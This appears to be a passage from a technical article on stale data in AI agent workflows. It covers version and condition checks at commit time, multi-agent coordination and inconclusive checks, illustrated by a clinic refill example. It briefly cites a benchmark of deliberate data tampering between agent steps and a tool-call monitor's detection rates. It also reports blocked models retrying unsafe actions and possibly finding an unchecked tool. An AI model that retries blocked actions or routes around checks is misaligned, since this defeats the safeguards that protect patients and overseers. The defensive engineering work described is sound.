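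How often this causes mistakes depends heavily on the task. Khan gave groups of agents three kinds of task. In 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions, respectively, an agent wrote something based on a value that had since changed. Khan designed the tasks with the lowest and highest rates to be extreme, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in practice.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examines 66 realistic tasks involving banking, travel, messaging and office work. In 56 of them, an early step reads something that a later step assumes is unchanged. The paper's test, TOCTOU-Bench, focuses on people who deliberately change the data, but an ordinary update can cause the same mistake.

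They tried three defences with GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's model solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. It judged the pairs from descriptions of the tools, without considering what the user had asked for.
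- Merging two calls into one tool cut the average time between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks, because the model no longer had to think in between.

With all three defences, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five, which could easily be chance. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 plans out of 66 (83%) that were vulnerable. It probably counts only the vulnerabilities the monitor detected, since the monitor detected 14% of those 55 plans, or about eight.

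Merging calls shortens a gap caused by the model's thinking time. If the clinic prepares an order on Monday and has a reason to wait until Thursday, merging can't help, and the agent has to check again on Thursday.

### Comparing versions before a write

A database can prevent changes during the gap by locking the record, but a clinic can't stop its nurses from editing a chart for three days. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed letting everyone work without locks and looking for conflicts at the end. They called the approach optimistic because it relies on conflicts being rare. Many systems now implement it with version numbers:

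1. The agent's software reads Mr Doyle's chart and records that it is version 12.
2. The agent prepares a change, such as marking the refill as approved.
3. The software submits the change on the condition that the chart is still at version 12.
4. The database compares the versions. If they match, it saves the change as version 13 in the same step. Otherwise it rejects the change, and the agent starts again from the current chart.

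Kung and Robinson assumed that transactions with a very long reading phase would be rare. Repeating a few milliseconds of work is trivial, but an agent that restarts may have to repeat several minutes of paid model time. Restarting is acceptable for the refill because the agent spent most of the three days waiting and can prepare a new order quickly.

HTTP supports the same check through the entity tags that caches use to revalidate their copies. When the agent submits a change to a chart, it includes in the "If-Match" field the tag it received with that chart, and the server makes the change only if the tag is still current. NHS Wales' *concurrency control* standard requires servers to return "412 Precondition Failed" if the tags differ and "428 Precondition Required" if the request has no tag. Google Cloud's *Prevent FHIR resource conflicts using ETags* describes the same method for patient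 records.

The check can fail without warning, though. Strauss points out in a discussion among HTTP specialists that a server that doesn't produce a tag for a record may ignore the condition and make the change anyway. A clinic should therefore test the check by deliberately submitting an old tag. *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State* (Jurkovikj, 2026), a proposed set of rules, requires every program that can change the data to follow those rules, including scheduled jobs and administrators' tools. If a nightly import edits charts without changing their tags, the agent's check will miss those edits.

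Comparing and writing also have to happen in a single step. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested a program that checked a record and then wrote to it separately. When they placed a change between the two steps, 45.5% of all its attempts were unsafe, the same as with no check. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% were unsafe. A separate check is therefore much better than none, but it can't guarantee that nothing has changed before the write.

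The software, rather than the language model, should keep track of the version. Zheng and colleagues compared the two arrangements using the same 3,456 proposed actions from three small models. When the model supplied the version number, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, compared with none when the software recorded it. Phi-4-mini, the worst of the three, gave a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. If a model reads version 17 but reports 18, and a harmful change then creates version 18, the check passes even though the model never saw that change.

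### Three checks on one refill

A version number shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters. Zheng and colleagues compare three commit checks. The first blocks an action if anything in the system has changed, the second if a record the agent read has changed, and the third if the condition that justifies the action no longer holds.

For the refill, the condition might be that the chart lists Mr Doyle as alive, the prescription is current and the chosen pharmacy has not changed. The table shows what each check would do on Thursday if only the event in the first column had happened since Monday.

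| Event since Monday | Has anything changed? | Has anything the agent read changed? | Does the condition still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another patient moves an appointment | Blocks | Sends | Sends |
| Mr Doyle's phone number changes | Blocks | Blocks | Sends |
| He dies and a nurse records it | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| A hospital adds a drug to his chart that interacts with this one | Blocks | Blocks | Sends |
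| He dies and nobody tells the clinic | Sends | Sends | Sends |

The first check is useless in a busy clinic, where some record changes every few minutes. The second delays a refill because a phone number changed. The third avoids both problems but misses the new drug because nobody included drug interactions in the condition.

Zheng and colleagues measured both kinds of error on 16 operations in a test database, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access. They made a harmful or harmless change just before each write.

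| Check | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Harmful changes missed, covered by the condition | Types of harmful change missed, not covered by the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything changed | 100% | 0% | 2 of 5 |
| Anything the agent read changed | 80% | 0% | 2 of 5 |
| Condition no longer holds | 0% | 0% | 5 of 5 |

The percentages in the first column largely follow from the design of the test. The second check blocks exactly those changes that alter the record the agent read, so its 80% means that four in five harmless changes altered that record. In another system, the share could be much higher or lower. In a separate test with 16 programs constantly changing the data, 70% of the changes were harmless. Agents safely completed 77.8% of their attempts with the condition check, 33.5% with the second check and 3.5% with the first.

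The last column matters more for deciding how far to trust a condition. The five types of change included an expired approval and a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete. The condition check let the action through in every trial. The other two checks missed the new reference and an exhausted quota because both changes were in other tables and didn't alter the versions those checks compared.

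Adding the missing condition wasn't always enough. When another program was still adding the reference, the check missed it, and the agent deleted the file in all 100 trials. The researchers fixed this by having both programs lock the file's record before checking, which raised the typical deletion time from 2.1 to 2.3 milliseconds.

The second check also has a weakness, because the software has to know what the agent read. S-Bus, the checking program from the PlanFence experiment, reconstructs this from the requests each agent sends. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) reports that in one workload, requests made during a step covered only 26.1% of what the agent used in that step. Agents also rely on material they read earlier and still have in their context. A log of the whole session covers much more, but Khan estimates that it still captures less than 70% of what agents used.

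#### Using a version change as a prompt to look

A clinic can combine these checks. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) treats a changed version as a reason to check the condition again. The paper's program, ATR, stores the facts and conditions behind each pending action. When a fact changes, ATR checks only the conditions that depend on it, then selects one of four outcomes.

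In their example, an agent proposes an £80 refund under a limit of £100. If the limit falls to £90, ATR keeps the proposed refund. If the customer's display name changes, ATR refreshes the name. If the product turns out not to be defective, the agent has to replan. If another worker has already paid the refund, ATR blocks the second payment. In Mr Doyle's case, if his phone number changed, ATR would refresh it on the order so that the pharmacy could text him. If he chose a different pharmacy, the agent would have to replan, and if his death were recorded, ATR would block the refill.

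ATR reached the intended outcome in all 210,000 runs, but the runs repeated only 15 cases, and none used a language model. The developers also wrote the conditions. When they randomly removed the link between the decisive fact and the action in 10% of cases, ATR wrongly approved 9.97% of the unsafe actions, so almost every missing link led to a wrong approval.

To guard against missing links, ATR can connect an action to everything the agent read. If a connected fact changes and no condition covers it, the program requests a new plan or blocks the action. The clinic could do the same but exempt a few fields that never affect a refill, such as the phone number and preferred calling time, to reduce disruption. A new drug in the chart would then trigger a review even though nobody had written a rule about interactions.

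#### What the agent learns from a block

A blocked agent may try again. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations after blocking an action that was no longer safe.

| What the model received | Tried the unsafe action again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
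| A required condition has failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| The specific condition that failed and its current value | 1.6% |

The commit check would block these attempts too, but each one wastes time, and an agent that keeps trying may find another tool that has no check. "Mr Doyle's status changed to deceased on Wednesday" is therefore a better message than "version conflict". These were small models, and larger ones may need less explanation.

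### When the chart and the order are in different systems

A database can check a condition and write the result in one step only if it holds both the data being checked and the record being written. Mr Doyle's chart is in the clinic's database, but his order goes to the pharmacy's database. The pharmacy can check that its own record of him is unchanged, but that doesn't show whether the clinic's chart has changed.

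Lyu, Ren and colleagues demonstrated the problem by changing a refund policy after ATR's check but before the payment. The payment system checked only the order's version, and the refund went through in all 100 trials. When it also checked the policy's version, it rejected all 100 refunds. Zheng and colleagues got a similar result with permissions stored in a separate service. When they withdrew a permission just after the check, the action still went ahead.

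Most pharmacies can't check a clinic's charts, so the clinic has to keep the gap as short as possible. *REVISE* (2026) describes a system for agent workflows that holds the effects of tool calls until its final check succeeds. The clinic could similarly keep each refill in an outgoing queue in its own database, and mark it "released" only in a step that also checks the chart. A program would then send it within seconds. If a nurse records the death before that step, the order stays in the queue. If she records it afterwards, the chart shows that an order is on its way, so the agent has to send the pharmacy a cancellation.

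### Several agents changing the same data

When several agents work on the same records, each can make the others' information out of date. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent repairs every service that runs a faulty version of some software, while another copies one of those services for a test release. The second agent makes its copy after the first has listed the services to repair but before it has repaired that one, so the copy is faulty and the first agent misses it. Both agents report success, and the faulty copy remains.

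The researchers compared several ways of preventing such mistakes in ten workloads, with ten trials each.

| Method | Speed compared with running the agents one after the other | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | Correct result in only 13% of trials |
| Locks | 1.04 times | Agents blocked each other 0.81 times per trial |
| Version checks with a full restart | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial and 83% more tokens |
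| CoAgent | 1.4 times | Wrong result in about 5% of trials |

Locks and restarts work poorly for agents because agents read a lot of data and work slowly. For example, an agent that lists a whole directory before changing one file conflicts with anyone who changes any file in that directory.

When one agent changes something another has read, CoAgent notifies the agent that read it. That agent then decides whether the change matters and fixes only the affected part of its work. In the example, the second agent learned of the repair and corrected the software version in its copy, which took 6.4 seconds, compared with about 29 seconds for restarting.

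Agents could keep notifying each other forever, since each one's correction might disrupt the other's work. CoAgent avoids this by ranking the agents before they start and sending notifications only from earlier agents to later ones. It also stores a way to undo each change. Emails and payments can't be undone, so before sending one, an agent has to wait until all the agents ranked before it have finished.

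In 5 of 100 trials, an agent received a notification and misjudged whether it mattered. The agents ran on a cheap model, DeepSeek v4 flash, and the researchers expect stronger models to do better. They also built every pair of tasks to conflict, so ordinary work would need fewer repairs and the other methods would look better. In Khan's tests, for example, a form of version checking added only about 8% to the tokens used in one workload.

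CoAgent counts a result as correct if the agents could have produced it by working one after the other, which may not suit a clinic. Suppose one agent records news from phone calls and another sends refills. If the refill agent ranks first, CoAgent hides the other agent's changes from it, so the refill agent may still read that Mr Doyle is alive after the chart lists him as dead. If it then sends his refill, CoAgent counts the result as correct, because it is the same as if the refill had gone out before his daughter called. The clinic should therefore rank the agent that records news ahead of the refill agent.

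### An unchanged record and an unchanged world

Every check so far compares one record with another. If Mr Doyle dies on Tuesday and nobody tells the clinic, his chart is still at version 12 on Thursday and still lists him as alive. The version and condition checks both pass, so the order goes out. The safety proof by Lyu, Ren and colleagues explicitly assumes that any change able to affect a condition also changes the version that the program checks.

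This assumption is reasonable for facts that the organisation itself decides. A prescription is current if the doctor's order in the system is current, and an appointment slot is free if the calendar lists it as free. Some facts in the tests above were of this kind, such as whether a refund had been paid or an approval was in force. An organisation doesn't decide others, such as whether a product is defective, but the researchers made every change in the stored data itself, so a check of the record could catch every harmful change that its conditions covered. A patient's death or change of address, however, happens outside the clinic's records and can only be entered in them later.

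With a death rate of 4% a year, the chance that Mr Doyle dies between Monday and Thursday is about 0.03%. If someone last saw him 120 days ago, the chance that he has died since is about 1.3%. Even a check that detected every death in those three days would address only about a fortieth of the risk. The clinic's records fall far short of detecting every death, and some of the clinicians at UCLA who authorised refills after a patient's death were working from charts that listed the patient as alive.

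The clinic can make its check more useful by including the observation time. It could require that somebody has had contact with the patient in the past 120 days, rather than that the chart lists him as alive. Mr Doyle would pass on Monday but fail by Thursday, when the last contact would be 123 days old, even though nobody had edited his chart. This applies an expiry date at the moment of action, and the number of days should depend on the effort of a call and the harm of a mistake.

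The agent also has to read the original record, because a database often keeps copies on several machines and a copy may lag behind. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests such delays, among other failures, in cases where an action succeeds but a later check still returns the earlier state. If a nurse records the death at 9:00 and the agent checks a delayed copy at 9:01, that copy will still list him as alive.

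### When a check is inconclusive

Checks often end without a clear answer. The clinic's database may not respond, a phone call may go unanswered, or the last contact may be too old. The agent can then go ahead, delay the action, consult a second source or ask a person.

ATR blocks irreversible actions when a required check is missing or times out. That works for refunds, since a customer can usually wait another day. But blocking a medicine refill can be more dangerous than sending it, because a living patient may run out. If the chance that Mr Doyle has died is 1.3%, withholding his refill makes sense only if sending it to a dead patient would do at least 76 times as much harm as withholding it from a living one.

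The right response also depends on which fact is in doubt, as in these examples from the clinic.

| Action and doubt | Can the clinic reverse it? | Worse mistake | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder for a check-up; no recent contact | No, once he or his family has read it | Sending it to a bereaved family | Hold it for two days while staff call |
| Refill of seizure medication; no recent contact | Yes, until someone collects it | Leaving a living patient without it | Send it on time and ask the pharmacist to confirm who collects it |
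| Refill of a blood thinner; the doctor may have changed the dose | Not after he takes it | Either could be serious | Ask the doctor or pharmacist the same day |
| Ending all prescriptions; unconfirmed report of death | Only partly, since missed doses may already have done harm | Ending them for a living patient | Keep them active and call the household |
| Sharing results with his daughter; he may have withdrawn consent | No | Sharing them without consent | Hold until he confirms |

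A hold needs a deadline and a plan for what happens if nobody answers by then. If Mr Doyle has tablets until Sunday, staff have from Thursday to Saturday to reach him. If they can't, the clinic could order a week's supply instead of a month's. That would keep him supplied if he is alive and leave his family fewer tablets to return if he has died.

Another copy of the same chart adds nothing as a second source, and finding no entry in the public Death Master File adds little. The pharmacy's collection records are more useful, especially if the pharmacist remembers speaking to Mr Doyle himself.

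The agent may also be unsure whether it has already acted. If the connection fails after the agent sends an order, the pharmacy may not have received it, but sending it again could give Mr Doyle twice the medicine. Before resending, the agent should ask the pharmacy whether it has the order. Giving each order a unique number also lets the pharmacy discard a duplicate.

Asking a person takes time, and the facts can change again before they answer. *Managing resource contention* (dennispatterson, 2018), by a contributor to CDS Hooks, a standard for software that makes suggestions to doctors, describes this problem with proposed changes to a patient's record. Somebody could edit the record before the doctor accepted a suggestion, and the suggestion had no way to specify which version of the record it was based on. If a nurse approves Mr Doyle's refill on Thursday afternoon, the agent has to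 repeat the commit check before sending it on Friday morning. If the chart has changed in a way that could affect her decision, the agent should show her the change and ask again.
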